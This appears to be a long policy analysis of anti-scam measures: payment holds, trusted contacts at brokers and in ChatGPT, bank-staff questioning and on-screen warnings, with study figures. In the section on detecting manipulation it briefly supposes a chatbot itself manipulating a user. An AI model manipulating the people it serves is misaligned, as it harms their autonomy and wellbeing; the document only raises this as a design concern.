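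British banks used to have until the end of the next business day to get most payments to the recipient's bank, unless they refused them. Since October 2024 they have been able to take another 72 hours if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud or dishonesty and need the time to contact the customer or someone else, such as the police. Banks can choose whether to use this power, which covers customers of any age. If they do, they must tell the customer about the delay and pay any interest or late fees it causes.

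A three-day hold should be long enough to reach someone whom a pop-up frightened that morning, but it leaves very little time to change the mind of a man who has spent four months talking to a woman he hopes to marry. Most American holds last longer, but many cover only older customers and people with impairments.

Singapore's Protection from Scams Act, which took effect in July 2025, lets police order banks to restrict a person's accounts if the police reasonably believe the person is about to send money to a scammer. The order can block transfers, cash-machine withdrawals and new borrowing for 30 days, and the police can renew it up to five times. The customer can ask for access to money for living expenses and can appeal to the Commissioner of Police. The government presented these orders as a last resort for people who still believe the scammer after their bank, their family and the police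 have all tried to talk them out of it.

| Power | Who decides | Who is covered | Longest delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 2165, American brokers | Broker | People aged 65 and over, and younger adults with an impairment | 55 business days (145 proposed) |
| Rule 2166, American brokers (proposed) | Broker | Any adult | 10 business days |
| Texas bank law | Bank, unless an agency or the police request a hold | People aged 65 and over, and disabled adults | 10 business days, plus 30 at an agency's request |
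| British payment rules | Bank | Any customer | 72 hours beyond the normal deadline |
| Singapore's scam law | Police | Any individual | 30 days, renewable up to 180 |

Singapore's system solves two problems that the others don't. A bank that obeys a police order doesn't have to worry about being sued or offending a good customer. The police can also send the order to all the country's main banks at once. A British or American hold binds only the firm that placed it, so a determined victim can try again the same day from an account at another firm.

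However, a Singaporean order is much more intrusive than a broker's hold. The hold stops only one suspicious wire and doesn't affect the rest of the account. Under the order, a competent adult may have to ask the police for grocery money, and appeals go to the head of the same police force.

### How often firms use their powers

Judging how well holds work requires knowing how often firms use them and what happens next, and there is little public data on either. Britain's 72-hour power had been in force for more than 19 months when the Treasury minister Rachel Blake (2026) answered an MP's question about how effective it had been. In *Payments*, her written answer of 11 June, she said that the Treasury discusses the subject with the Financial Conduct Authority, the responsible regulator, but "does not collect data on it".

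Surveys of banks could fill part of the gap, but a small one would be imprecise. If half of a random sample of 40 banks that had used holds reported a good result, the true share among all such banks could be anywhere from about 35 to 65 per cent. The sample probably wouldn't be random, since banks that are proud of their fraud teams are more likely to answer a survey about fraud. Banks also don't always learn how a case ended. A customer who gives up on a held payment may have recognised the scam, or may have sent the money some other way.

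For each hold, a firm could easily record the sum, the length of the delay, whether the customer cancelled or insisted on paying, and whether anyone reported a fraud in the following six months. A regulator that collected these records could estimate both the money saved and the number of honest payments delayed. Without them, researchers have to look for the effect of holds indirectly, in crime figures and fraud reports.

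### What happened when states allowed holds

The most thorough study, *Deputizing financial institutions to fight elder abuse* (Carlin, Umar and Yi, 2023), examines state laws that followed NASAA's model or had similar provisions. The laws let financial professionals, mostly brokers and investment advisers, delay an older client's suspicious withdrawal and call a trusted contact, but require neither. By the end of 2020, 30 states had such laws. Because the states adopted them at different times, the researchers could compare states with and without a law in the same month.

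The method is called difference-in-differences. Suppose monthly reports of exploitation rise from 1.0 to 1.6 per county in states without a law, and from 1.0 to 1.4 in states that adopt one. The law's estimated effect is a reduction of 0.2 monthly reports per county, the difference between the two increases. This estimate is valid only if both groups would have followed the same path without the law. No one can prove that they would have, but it is plausible here because reports followed similar trends in both groups before the laws took effect, and the timing of adoption had no clear link to earlier levels of abuse, the number of older residents or their income.

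The researchers' first measure was the number of suspicious activity reports about elder exploitation. Banks and brokers must send these to the US Treasury when they suspect wrongdoing in a transaction of at least $5,000. The data covered 3,139 counties from 2014 to 2020 and averaged 1.3 reports per county per month. In an August 2022 draft, Carlin and colleagues estimated that the laws reduced this monthly average by 0.186 reports, or 14.3 per cent. That is about two fewer reports per county each year. Rice Business, summarising the published paper, gives the reduction as 15 per cent.

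The effect grew from 9 per cent of the average after one year to 23 per cent after two. A gradual increase is plausible because firms had to train staff and ask clients to name contacts before they could make much use of the laws.

The second measure was crime that local police recorded and reported to the FBI. The researchers counted financial crimes in which someone over 65 lost money, and compared them with crimes against people aged 50 to 64 in the same state and month. Crimes against the older group fell by 3.9 per cent of the average after one year and 7.2 per cent after two. A typical state recorded about 51 such crimes a month, so the second-year reduction was fewer than four a month per state. The reduction was greater for crimes that cost the victim more than about $700.

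Treasury reports fell most where there were more investment advisers per head, and the laws had no effect in counties with no advisers or brokers. The number of brokers made little difference once the researchers accounted for the number of advisers. Advisers usually know their clients' plans and families, while brokers often just carry out orders, so advisers are more likely to notice when something is wrong.

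This is weak evidence that Rule 2165, the national rule covering brokers, did not prevent much exploitation. If it had, state laws passed after it should have had less effect than earlier ones, but the researchers found no significant difference between the two groups. The comparison is too imprecise to show that the rule was useless.

The laws also seem to have helped isolated people most. The effect was weaker in counties where residents had more Facebook friendships with one another and where there were more religious congregations per head. An isolated person's adviser may be the only one who notices a new friend and an urgent wire transfer, which attentive neighbours might otherwise ask about.

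The result about isolation deserves some caution because it reversed between drafts. The first version, *Deputization* (Carlin, Umar and Yi, 2020), concluded that the laws worked better where social ties were stronger, based partly on larger reductions in places with larger religious congregations. The later drafts and the published paper reached the opposite conclusion.

The size of the main effect also changed. The 2020 version reported a 4 to 6 per cent fall in suspected cases and a 4.5 per cent fall in personal bankruptcies, which the published abstract does not mention. Another draft of *Deputization* reported a 6 to 9 per cent fall in abuse. A draft under the later title, *Deputizing Financial Institutions to Fight Elder Abuse*, reported 0.3 fewer cases per county per month by the second year and 0.6 fewer by the fourth.

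Some of these figures are averages over the whole period and others apply to a particular year, so they conflict less than they seem to. The later drafts also covered more years and more states with laws. Every version found a reduction, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than any single percentage.

### Whether fewer reports mean less abuse

Reports can fall even if exploitation doesn't. For example, an adviser who can now phone a client's daughter may learn that an unfamiliar payee is a builder fixing the roof, and so have nothing to report.

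A successful hold on a large payment should not reduce the number of reports, because firms have to report attempted transactions as well as completed ones. If a broker stops a suspicious $50,000 wire and saves all the money, the case still produces a report. If the laws lowered the number of reports, they must have discouraged people from attempting exploitation or helped staff catch it before it reached $5,000. Carlin and colleagues suggest that relatives may hear about the new safeguards when a client names a trusted contact, and be deterred. The Treasury figures could therefore miss much of the benefit of holds, and they don't measure how much money the laws saved.

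Two checks make it more likely that the fall was real. Reports about insider trading and terrorist financing did not drop in the states with new laws, so firms had not simply become less diligent about filing reports. The police figures are stronger evidence, because they come from a separate source and count only crimes in which the victim lost money, which excludes false alarms such as a cleared-up misunderstanding about a builder.

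The police figures also have limitations. In 2013 the agencies that contributed to the FBI's system covered only about a third of the American population. Half the crimes involved losses of less than about $700, far less than the life savings lost in the worst scams. Still, figures from two independent sources moved in the same direction, so the laws probably led to a modest reduction in the financial exploitation of older people.

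The study can't show how much of the effect came from holds, because the laws introduced holds and calls to trusted contacts together. Alabama's head of securities regulation told the researchers that nine out of ten cases there were handled by calling the contact, with a hold as the last resort. The power to place a hold may still have mattered in those cases, since a phone call is more useful when the money can't leave in the meantime.

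The firms that gained the power to place holds also don't match the firms that filed the reports. Only five of the 30 states covered every kind of financial institution, yet banks and similar institutions filed 72 per cent of the reports, and standalone brokerage firms filed only 1.5 per cent. Carlin and colleagues point out that large banking groups employ many brokers and advisers, which may well explain the mismatch but makes the study poor evidence about holds at an ordinary bank counter.

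The most important limit for AI-powered scams is that the fall appeared in reports from banks, which mainly involve theft by relatives and carers, but not in reports from money transmitters and similar businesses, which mainly involve scams from overseas. The researchers expected this, because those businesses don't employ the advisers and brokers who gained the new powers. But it means the study provides little evidence about exploitation by distant strangers. A nephew who knows that his aunt's adviser might call his mother has good reason to leave his aunt's account alone. A scam compound in Southeast Asia probably doesn't know about Alabama's securities law, and software that costs about a dollar a day per target can keep trying whether or not the last victim's bank stopped the payment. Holds will do little to deter such an operation, so they have to stop the money itself.

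## Trusted contacts in brokerages and in chatbots

A hold delays a payment, but someone still has to talk the customer out of making it. The broker's fraud team may fail, because its staff are strangers and scammers often tell victims to distrust them. A daughter or an old friend has a better chance. A trusted contact is a person the customer names in advance. The firm may alert this person, who gains no power over the account. American brokers have had to ask customers for a trusted contact since February 2018. In May 2026 OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, borrowed the term for a feature that alerts someone if a user seems to be at risk of suicide.

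### What the role includes

Suppose the 78-year-old widow who wants to wire $180,000 to a "friend" has named her daughter as her trusted contact. The broker may phone the daughter, who can tell the firm what she knows and talk to her mother. The daughter can't see the account, place a trade or cancel the wire.

Other arrangements would give the daughter much more power. With power of attorney or guardianship, she could move the money on her mother's behalf, and as a joint owner of the account she could usually withdraw it without asking. These powers would help her stop a scammer, but they would also make it easier for her to steal. The widow gives up only some privacy by naming a trusted contact, so she can sensibly do it years before she needs help.

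### What brokers must ask, and what they may disclose

FINRA's *4512. Customer Account Information* requires brokers to make reasonable efforts to get the name and contact details of an adult the firm can call. If the customer refuses, the firm can still open the account. The firm must also try to get or update the details when it periodically reviews the customer's records. The rule covers customers of every age, but not institutions or anyone with at least $50 million in assets.

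The firm has to explain in writing, when the account opens, that it may contact this person and disclose information about the account for any of these purposes:

- to deal with possible financial exploitation;
- to check the customer's current contact details or state of health;
- to find out whether the customer has a guardian, executor, trustee or someone with power of attorney;
- to do anything else that Rule 2165 permits, such as telling the contact about a hold.

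Rule 4512 never requires the firm to call the trusted contact. The firm must notify the contact only if it places a hold. According to FINRA, the SEC has confirmed that these disclosures comply with the federal privacy rule for brokers, so privacy is no longer a good reason to withhold them.

Rule 4512 sets no precise limit on how much the broker may reveal. He could tell the daughter the amount and the payee, or say only that her mother may be the target of a scam and suggest that she ask about it. Carlin and colleagues quote a script like the second from a credit-union trade group. Saying less protects the widow's privacy better, but a daughter who doesn't know what the payment is will find it harder to argue with her mother.

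The rule doesn't require anyone to get the daughter's agreement or tell her she is the contact. She may first learn of it when a stranger calls about her mother's money, which is also how many scams begin. NASAA (2026) has asked FINRA to consider requiring firms to verify the contact's identity before disclosing anything. The daughter should also verify the caller's identity by hanging up and dialing the brokerage's published number.

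### How many investors name someone

Most investors have no trusted contact, or don't know whether they have one. *Investors in the United States* (2025), a FINRA Foundation survey of 2,861 Americans with investment accounts outside retirement plans, found that 53 per cent had not authorised a contact in 2024 and 42 per cent had, up from 38 per cent in 2021. At that pace, the share with a contact would reach half in about 2030.

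Of the investors without a contact, 81 per cent did not recall being asked for one. They made up about 43 per cent of everyone surveyed, slightly more than the share who had a contact. Some had probably skipped a box on a long form and forgotten it. But NASAA notes that FINRA's examiners found some firms were failing to ask. One firm had left the question out of the letter it sends customers every three years to update their records. Other firms asked for a name without explaining in writing when they might call that person.

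Among investors without a contact, 49 per cent said they would be willing to name one. If all of them did, coverage would rise to about 68 per cent. Fewer would do so, because saying yes in a survey is easier than filling in a form. Still, asking people properly would probably help more than anything else.

In a pending August 2026 filing, FINRA proposed two other changes. Firms could use the term "emergency contact", which customers already know from hospitals and employers, and customers could choose one person for all their present and future accounts with a firm. Some people now name a contact on one account and overlook the others.

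SIFMA, the brokers' trade group, supports the new term and expects clients to understand it more easily. NASAA worries that they will misunderstand it. A client might name a neighbour who has her spare key, in case she falls at home, and be dismayed when a broker tells that neighbour about her finances. NASAA also wants firms to confirm the choice at least once a year. That seems wise if a single answer is to cover future accounts, because a client may later divorce the husband she named.

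No published trial seems to have tested whether the new term would increase uptake. FINRA's guidance in *Regulatory Notice 22-31* lists practices for obtaining contacts but doesn't show which of them work. A large broker could easily run a trial by randomly sending customers without a contact one of two letters that differed only in the term. If 10 per cent responded to one and 13 per cent to the other, about 1,800 customers per letter would usually be enough to detect the difference. To test NASAA's objection as well, the firm could then ask those who responded what they thought they had agreed to.

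### Whether calling the contact prevents losses

There is no good direct evidence that calling a trusted contact prevents losses, because Carlin and colleagues couldn't separate the effect of the calls from that of the holds in their study.

A trial that counted losses would have to be very large. Suppose 1 per cent of customers would lose money to fraud over three years, naming a trusted contact reduces that risk by a third, and better letters persuade an extra 5 per cent of customers to name one. The letters would then prevent fewer than two losses per 10,000 customers, and a trial would need more than five million people in each group to detect this reliably.

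Studying customers whose payments already look suspicious would be more practical. A firm could randomly choose whether to call the trusted contact immediately or only if the customer still insisted on paying the next day. If calling immediately raised the share of customers who cancelled from 30 to 40 per cent, about 350 cases in each group would usually be enough to detect the difference. The firm would also have to check what happened later, since cancelling a payment doesn't always prevent a scam.

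### When the contact is the exploiter

People usually choose a relative or close friend as their trusted contact, but relatives and friends can also exploit them. Carlin and colleagues cite a study by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, of a random sample of 1,051 cases of elder financial exploitation that financial firms had reported. Strangers were suspects in 51 per cent of the cases, family members in 36 per cent, caregivers in 25 per cent and fiduciaries, who have a legal duty to act in the person's interest, in 7 per cent. The figures add up to more than 100 per cent because a case can have several kinds of suspect.

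The average loss was $17,000 when the suspect was a stranger and $50,200 when the victim knew the suspect. If each group accounted for about half the cases, people the victims knew took roughly three-quarters of the money. That share may have changed since the CFPB published these figures in 2019.

Given these figures, a broker who suspects exploitation can't assume that the trusted contact he is about to call is innocent. The sample contains only cases in which a firm already suspected exploitation, so we can't conclude that a third of all trusted contacts are thieves.

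The rules let a firm avoid alerting a contact it reasonably believes is involved, but this exception helps only if the firm already suspects the right person. Suppose a man who is his mother's trusted contact has persuaded her to wire $60,000 to a company he secretly owns. Her broker doesn't recognise the company and phones him. The son says it is a roofing business, so the broker releases the payment, and the son now knows that the brokerage is watching.

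The broker could have reduced the risk by speaking to the mother alone first, and by asking the son whether she had any large expenses coming up before mentioning the company. The broker should also give less weight to a contact's reassurance than to a contact's alarm, because an exploiter has a motive to say that all is well. But alarm can also be self-interested, as when a son who expects to inherit calls his mother's genuine gift to her new husband a scam.

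NASAA suggests letting customers name a second contact in case the first is unavailable or compromised. A second contact makes it harder for one exploiter to control what the firm hears, unless the exploiter chose both.

Scammers who are strangers can also become trusted contacts. A woman in a romance scam might well name the man she believes is her fiancé, and Rule 4512 requires only that he be an adult. When the broker calls him, he will vouch for the payment. A scammer with a voice-cloning tool could also impersonate a brother or a family lawyer. A firm should be wary of any contact a customer added shortly before making an unusual payment.

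### People with nobody to name

Some customers have outlived their friends and have no family they trust. Romance-baiting gangs prefer to target such people. Of the investors without a trusted contact, 51 per cent didn't say they were willing to name one. Some may have nobody to name, but the survey figures don't separate these investors from those who simply want privacy.

Under Rule 4512, the contact can be a lawyer, an accountant or a neighbour as well as a relative, although a lawyer may charge and a neighbour would learn private information about the customer. The customer's own broker is a poor choice, because the aim is to bring in someone from outside and the broker may be the one exploiting the customer. FINRA's *Trusted Contact Persons* explains that FINRA separately restricts brokers from becoming a customer's heir or holding power of attorney.

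If the firm can reach neither the customer nor a contact, NASAA suggests that staff take their concerns to a supervisor or the authorities and record their attempts. The same approach would suit a customer who never named anyone. Social workers are slower to respond than relatives, so a firm may need to hold the payment for longer. Carlin and colleagues found a stronger effect in isolated areas, which offers some hope for these customers, though the researchers couldn't tell which clients had named a contact.

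### How ChatGPT's Trusted Contact works

OpenAI launched its version on 7 May 2026. It grew out of alerts for the parents of teenage users, which the company introduced after a lawsuit by the parents of a 16-year-old who had killed himself, according to heise online's *ChatGPT introduces optional trusted contact for mental health crises*. OpenAI rejected the parents' accusations. The adult feature is optional and works only with personal accounts, not those that employers or universities provide. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) and the help page *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT* describe these steps:

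1. The user enters one adult's name and email address in the settings and can add a phone number.
2. That person receives an invitation explaining the role and has a week to accept. The feature stays off until they do.
3. Software monitors the user's conversations for signs of a serious risk of suicide.
4. If the software flags a conversation, ChatGPT tells the user that OpenAI may alert the contact. It encourages the user to get in touch with the contact first and suggests ways to begin.
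5. A small team of trained reviewers assesses the conversation. OpenAI aims to do this in under an hour.
6. If the reviewers also see a serious concern, the contact receives a short message by email, text, WhatsApp or the ChatGPT app.

The message tells the contact that suicide came up in a worrying way and asks them to check in. It includes advice on how to talk to the user but no quotations or transcript, and it warns that the system may have misread the conversation. OpenAI tells users not to rely on the feature alone, since the contact may be asleep or unreachable.

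The launch statement described the trigger as talk of self-harm, while the help page refers more narrowly to suicide. Neither version covers fraud or manipulation. If a woman tells ChatGPT that she is about to send her savings to a fiancé she has never met, ChatGPT may advise her not to, but it won't alert the daughter she named as her trusted contact.

OpenAI does not appear to have published how many people use the feature, how many alerts it has sent or how many were mistaken. Uptake is probably much lower than among investors. Brokers have to ask each customer for a contact, and after six years fewer than half of customers had named one. A ChatGPT user has to find the feature in a settings menu, and the contact they choose then has to accept within a week. People in a crisis may be the least likely to set it up, so the feature will mostly protect those who did so while they were well.

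According to SecurityBrief Asia, critics of conversational AI have questioned whether companies can reliably recognise a crisis and direct people to help without invading their privacy. OpenAI's human reviewers should prevent some false alerts, but they also reduce privacy, because strangers may read a conversation that the user thought only a machine would see. The reviewers also can't catch a crisis that the software missed.

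### The two designs compared

| | Brokers | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | The customer names someone, who need not agree | The user and the contact must both agree |
| Trigger | Suspected exploitation, or questions about the customer's health, whereabouts or legal representative | Signs of a serious risk of suicide |
| Who decides | The firm's staff | Software, then human reviewers |
| Warning to the user | General written notice when the account opens | Specific notice before each review |
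| What the contact learns | Information about the account | The general concern, with no chat details |
| What the firm can pause | A payment or trade, where the law or contract allows a hold | Nothing |
| Withdrawal | Rule 4512 doesn't require the firm to tell a contact whom the customer removes | The user can remove the contact in the settings, and the contact receives a notice |

OpenAI's approach to consent is better because a contact who has accepted the role knows that a message might come and has had a chance to discuss it with the user. Brokers could copy this cheaply by sending each new contact an invitation. They shouldn't make the role depend on a reply within a week, though, because a busy son who ignored the email might still be useful when the broker phoned.

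The warning before each review makes sense when the risk is suicide, because it may prompt the user to ask for help, but it could backfire with fraud. A victim who learned that her daughter was about to get an alert might tell the scammer, who would have an hour to prepare her answers or persuade her to call the daughter first with a harmless explanation. A broker can phone the daughter without giving the scammer that time to prepare.

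Brokers can also hold a customer's money while they wait for a trusted contact to call back. ChatGPT alerts a trusted contact but doesn't pause anything, so the alert works as a circuit breaker only if that person gets through to the user in time.

### What an alert for manipulation would have to detect

People at risk of suicide often mention it, and OpenAI's software can look for those words. A scam victim usually doesn't know that anything is wrong, and she may sound happy and in love, or pleased with her investments. To detect manipulation, the software would therefore have to assess whether her beliefs are true, using only what she types or pastes into ChatGPT, because the scammer's messages are on WhatsApp or a dating app.

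Suppose a man asks ChatGPT how to move $80,000 into cryptocurrency, and the next day asks how to answer his bank's questions about the transfer. Many investors ask such questions for ordinary reasons, but his could suggest a scam if he had mentioned three weeks earlier that a woman he met online, and has never seen in person, was teaching him to trade. A system could detect this pattern only by connecting conversations over weeks, which requires far more surveillance than flagging a single exchange about suicide.

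The most defensible trigger would be narrow. It could require a planned payment, a person the user has never met, and a sign of deception, such as an instruction to lie to the bank. Human reviewers could then decide whether they reasonably believed fraud was involved, much as a broker does before placing a hold.

Manipulation that doesn't involve money would be much harder to handle. A new partner may be turning a man against his friends, or the man may have good reasons to drop them. A reviewer who reads only his chats can't tell which, and an alert to his sister could reveal a relationship or a change of religion that he has kept from her. If the chatbot is doing the manipulating, the company can see both sides of the conversation, but it has to judge its own product.

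A fraud alert would also need to include more detail than a suicide alert. A sister who learns that her brother may be suicidal knows to call him at once. If she learns only that he "may be the target of a scam", she doesn't know whom to ask about, and he will probably assure her that everything is fine. OpenAI could ask users, when they set up the feature, whether an alert may include the type of scam and the planned payment. Some people would gladly share these financial details while keeping the rest of their conversations private.

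### Whether a manipulator could get the contact removed

A manipulator who knew about the contact could probably talk the user into removing them. Scammers already persuade people to lie to their banks and hide payments from their families, and changing a setting is a much smaller request. OpenAI's *Adding and managing a trusted contact* mentions no waiting period when a user removes someone. The help pages also don't rule out removing the contact after ChatGPT has warned the user of a possible alert, while the reviewers are still deciding.

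The main safeguard is the notice sent to a trusted contact who is removed. A daughter who gets one can phone and ask why. But users also have to remove and re-invite a contact to correct a phone number, so the notice may not worry her. A scammer could have the victim tell her that her number was being corrected, then take her place by accepting an invitation himself. He could also move the victim to another chatbot.

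A user can remove a trusted contact faster than the contact can leave. Someone who has accepted the role has to ask OpenAI's support staff to remove them, which can take up to a week, according to OpenAI's *Declining or removing yourself as a trusted contact*. Delaying removals by the user would be more useful against manipulation. If a removed contact kept receiving alerts for a week, a scammer would have to keep the victim quiet for that long before the alerts stopped.

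The drawback is that some people need to remove a contact immediately. A woman who named her husband may discover that he is manipulating her, and another week of alerts to him could put her in danger. OpenAI could let users choose a delay when they set up the feature, and have a trained reviewer waive it for anyone who says they are afraid of their contact. A scammer could coach his victim to say this, so the reviewer would have to speak to her, preferably when she isn't also on the phone with the scammer.

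## Questions from bank staff and warnings on a screen

A trusted contact may not answer the phone, but a customer who wants a large sum in cash usually has to go through a bank employee, who can first ask what the money is for. Most victims now pay through a website or an app, though, where the question appears on a screen and the customer can dismiss it with a tap.

### What a trained teller does

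AARP, an advocacy organisation for Americans aged 50 and over, describes a case at a bank branch in Columbus, Ohio. A woman in her sixties asked for $15,000 in cash to buy her husband a boat. She was visibly shaken and refused a cashier's check or a wire transfer. The branch manager, India Pitts, recognised these as warning signs and took her into a private office.

The story about the boat was false. A man posing as a county sheriff had phoned to say she faced arrest for missing jury duty, and a fake captain and a fake judge had joined the call. They told her to pay a bond by depositing the cash at a cryptocurrency kiosk in a local store. The scammer was still on the line, but she had left her phone in the car, so he couldn't hear Pitts or tell her what to say. When a customer brings the phone in, staff need to get her to hang up before they ask questions.

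Pitts asked about the boat, and the woman couldn't give any details. An open question like "Where did you find the boat?" is harder for a coached customer than "Is anyone pressuring you?", because she has to invent an answer instead of just saying no. After 20 minutes the woman began to tell the real story. Pitts then asked why the police would want cash put into a kiosk, and brought in the bank's fraud department and the local police to confirm that the callers were impostors. Pitts also asked the woman to fetch her phone. The scammer had been on hold for 40 minutes, which the woman thought was odd for a sheriff.

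Even then she was not completely convinced, so she went to the police station, where officers told her there was no warrant. Pitts needed patience, a private room and help from outside the bank, and a teller with a queue of customers may have none of these. AARP also chose this case to promote its training, so it shows what good questioning looks like but not how often it succeeds.

### Why a question can work where advice did not

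*Do Awareness Campaigns Reduce Financial Fraud?*, a review of earlier research, finds little evidence that they do. Unlike a leaflet, a teller's question doesn't rely on the customer remembering earlier advice. It also makes her explain the payment aloud to someone who isn't frightened, which makes gaps in the story easier to notice.

A written warning can fail even when a teller hands it to the customer. Charlotte Cowles, a financial-advice columnist, withdrew $50,000 for a man who claimed to work for the CIA. In *The Day I Put $50,000 in a Shoe Box and Handed It to a Stranger* (2024), she recalls that the teller gave her the cash with a sheet of paper warning about scams, and that she thanked the teller and left.

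Live conversation may also help before a scam begins. The same review describes a 2003 study by AARP's foundation, in which volunteers phoned people listed on call sheets the FBI had seized from fraudsters. The volunteers reached 119 people and randomly assigned some of them to hear a control message about television shows. The study found that counselling by phone may reduce telemarketing fraud, but the small sample makes this weak evidence.

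### The BankSafe study

The best-known evidence on training bank staff comes from BankSafe, a free online course from AARP that takes about an hour. Employees watch videos of real situations and play a teller who must spot the signs of financial exploitation and decide what to ask. AARP and Virginia Tech's Center for Gerontology tested the course in a six-month pilot with 1,816 employees at 82 banks and credit unions in 11 states.

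Each trained employee saved customers an average of $865, compared with $70 for each untrained employee, according to AARP's *Incidence of Financial Exploitation Greatly Declines with BankSafe Training*. The totals were $900,915 and $54,384. Dividing the totals by the averages gives about 1,042 trained employees and 777 untrained ones, so the 1,816 employees must include both groups. Some press reports wrongly describe all of them as trained.

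More than half of the trained group's total came from one customer. Next Avenue's *The Elder Fraud Prevention Program That Works* reports that this person avoided losing $500,000. Without that case, about $401,000 remains, or $385 per trained employee, and the ratio between the groups falls from about 12:1 to 5.5:1.

That is still a large difference, but in a study of this size a few very large cases can outweigh all the others. If the customer with the $500,000 payment had gone to a different counter and an untrained employee had stopped it, the averages would have been about $713 for the untrained group and $385 for the trained one, and the course would have looked harmful.

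It is also unclear how the groups were formed. AARP calls the untrained employees a control group, but neither its public accounts nor Virginia Tech's short summary, the *AARP BankSafe Research Report*, mentions random assignment. AARP's *Bank Tellers Can Help Fight Financial Exploitation, Study Finds* describes them as employees who "didn't complete the training". If some of them started the course and gave up, they may already have been less interested in preventing fraud. Elsewhere, AARP says the comparison was with "other forms of training", which would make the study a test of BankSafe against rival courses.

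The institutions also chose to take part, by registering for the pilot. AARP recruited nearly 100 of them, but more than a dozen are missing from the final analysis. The course may not have been helping at the banks that dropped out.

The savings figures probably depend on what employees reported. Suppose two tellers each talk a customer out of a $5,000 withdrawal, but only the trained one recognises it as exploitation and records it. The course would appear to have saved $5,000, even though both customers kept their money. This could be a serious problem, because the trained group reported more than four times as many suspected incidents. Some of those extra reports must come from better detection, but others may come from better record-keeping.

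A stronger study would randomly assign whole branches to the course and measure later losses from the banks' records. Random assignment is practical in this field. In *Educating novice practitioners to detect elder financial abuse*, Harries, Davies and colleagues (2014) randomly allocated 154 trainee health and social care workers to training or no training and had both groups judge the same kinds of cases. But judging cases on a website is much easier than questioning a frightened customer.

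BankSafe is probably still worth using. If the true benefit were only a quarter of the $315 gap that remains without the largest case, it would still be about $79 per employee over six months, which compares well with an hour of a teller's pay. AARP's larger claims deserve more caution. It estimates that trained organisations have saved customers $400 million since the programme began, but that figure is based partly on the pilot and partly on self-reported data, so the $500,000 case may still be inflating it.

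The study is weaker evidence about scams by strangers. A family member was the suspect in 70 per cent of the cases in which staff saved money, and most of the course deals with exploitation by people the victim knows. A teller can watch a nephew answer every question for his aunt, but can't watch a scammer who phones her from another country.

### Bringing the police to the branch

Britain's Banking Protocol gives branch staff another option when their own questions fail. Staff who suspect that a customer is being defrauded can make an emergency call, and the police send officers to the branch. The scheme began as a London pilot in October 2016 and reached all 45 of the country's police forces in under two years, according to MoneyAge's *Banking protocol stops £25m being lost to fraud*.

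In one case from April 2025, two customers had paid a roofing company £16,000 for gutter work, and the roofers wanted another £15,000. They followed the customers to the bank and waited outside in their van. A bank employee called the police, who arrested both men. The *Annual Fraud Report 2026* from UK Finance, the banks' trade body, credits the scheme with preventing £58.8 million of theft in 2025, through 12,034 emergency calls that led to 136 arrests. The scheme prevented £54.7 million of theft in 2023, according to Which?'s *Fraudsters stole £1.17bn from victims in 2023*.

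"Prevented" most naturally means the amount the customer was trying to pay or withdraw when staff stepped in. In the roofing case that would be the second payment, of £15,000, since the first £16,000 had already gone. A total of these amounts includes money that customers later sent online from home, and money they would have decided not to send anyway. It leaves out later losses that the intervention prevented, such as a third payment the roofers might have come back for.

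Victims of authorised scams lost £35.8 million through branches in 2025. That figure covers bank transfers, while the £58.8 million that staff stopped also includes cash withdrawals, so the two can't be combined into a success rate.

The scheme led to one arrest for every 19 calls in its early period and one for every 88 in 2025, which suggests that its work has changed. More of the scammers are probably phoning from somewhere else, so there is nobody waiting outside to arrest. Staff may also be calling the police on weaker suspicions, though this explanation is less likely. When the scammer is elsewhere, the officer's main job is to convince the customer, as the officers in Columbus did.

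### Interventions by staff in Japan

Bank clerks in Japan speak to older customers who are withdrawing unusually large sums or talking on the phone at a cash machine. Convenience-store staff do the same when someone buys several prepaid cards, because scammers ask victims to read out the codes. Shop staff can't see a customer's account history, but a worried pensioner buying a stack of gift cards is a strong sign of a scam.

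Police forces count the scams that people stop in time. Kyoto Prefecture's *令和８年４月末の特殊詐欺認知・検挙等について* (2026), a regular police bulletin, has a heading for them next to the figures for losses and arrests. Like the British total, a count of prevented cases covers only attempts that someone noticed. Earlier counts also aren't directly comparable with those from 2026 onward, when the police began including investment and romance scams that start on social media under "special fraud", their term for scams by strangers who avoid meeting the victim.

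Despite vigilant counter staff, Japan's fraud losses almost doubled in 2025 to ¥142.3 billion, in 27,832 cases, according to *Fake Police Scams Double in Japan as Financial Losses from Fraud Soar*. Much of the recent growth came from transfers made away from the counter. The Japan Times (2025) reports that scammers posing as police officers tell people to transfer all their assets online so that investigators can "check" the money. People in their twenties and thirties made up nearly 40 per cent of the victims of these scams in the first seven months of 2025. In Hyogo Prefecture, losses through internet banking rose particularly steeply, according to the prefectural police's *令和７年中における特殊詐欺等の情勢について*.

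None of this shows that the staff are ineffective, since losses might have been even higher without them. But they can question only the people who come into the bank.

### When the scammer has coached the customer

The boat in Columbus was a cover story, and it failed because it lacked detail. A better-prepared customer would have had the model, the price and the seller's name ready. Coaching is a serious problem for tellers because the victim is the only person in the room who knows about the scammer, and has been coached to hide him.

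Some scammers turn the customer against the staff. UK Finance describes criminals who pose as police officers and ask people to join an undercover investigation into fraud at their own branch. A customer who believes this will see the teller as a suspect. Being asked what the money is for then seems to confirm the story, and a warning about fake police officers may sound like what a corrupt employee would say.

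More questions from the same teller won't help much here, because the customer needs to hear from someone outside the bank whom the scammer hasn't already discredited or impersonated. A uniformed officer who walks into the branch is harder to fake than a voice on the phone, and a police station is harder still. The teller can also help by checking the facts without relying on the customer's word, for example by asking to see the invoice and then ringing the company on a number found independently.

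AI could make coaching cheaper and more thorough. A gang could use it to produce photographs of the boat, a matching invoice and a cloned voice to answer the "seller's" phone, and to rehearse each victim on the questions her bank asks. These uses are plausible extensions of what the gangs already do, and they would weaken any check that relies on catching a customer without an answer. Calling a number that the scammer didn't supply would still work.

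Tellers should therefore be wary of treating a fluent answer as proof that nothing is wrong, since a well-rehearsed victim may sound as fluent as an honest customer. A stumbling answer is still good evidence of trouble. If the sum is large and the payee is new, a bank with the legal power to delay a payment can do so even when the customer's explanation is coherent.

### What screen warnings can do

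A bank's app can ask what a payment is for and show a matching warning. A customer who selects "investment", for example, might read that scammers often let people withdraw a small profit at first. There is very little public experimental evidence on how well such warnings stop real scam payments, but research on other computer warnings offers some guidance.

Warnings work better when people can't carry on without responding. In *You've Been Warned* (2008), Egelman, Cranor and Hong sent simulated phishing emails to 60 people and compared browser warnings for the fake sites. Of those who saw a warning that blocked the page until they made a choice, 79 per cent heeded it. Only one person heeded a passive warning, which didn't block the page.

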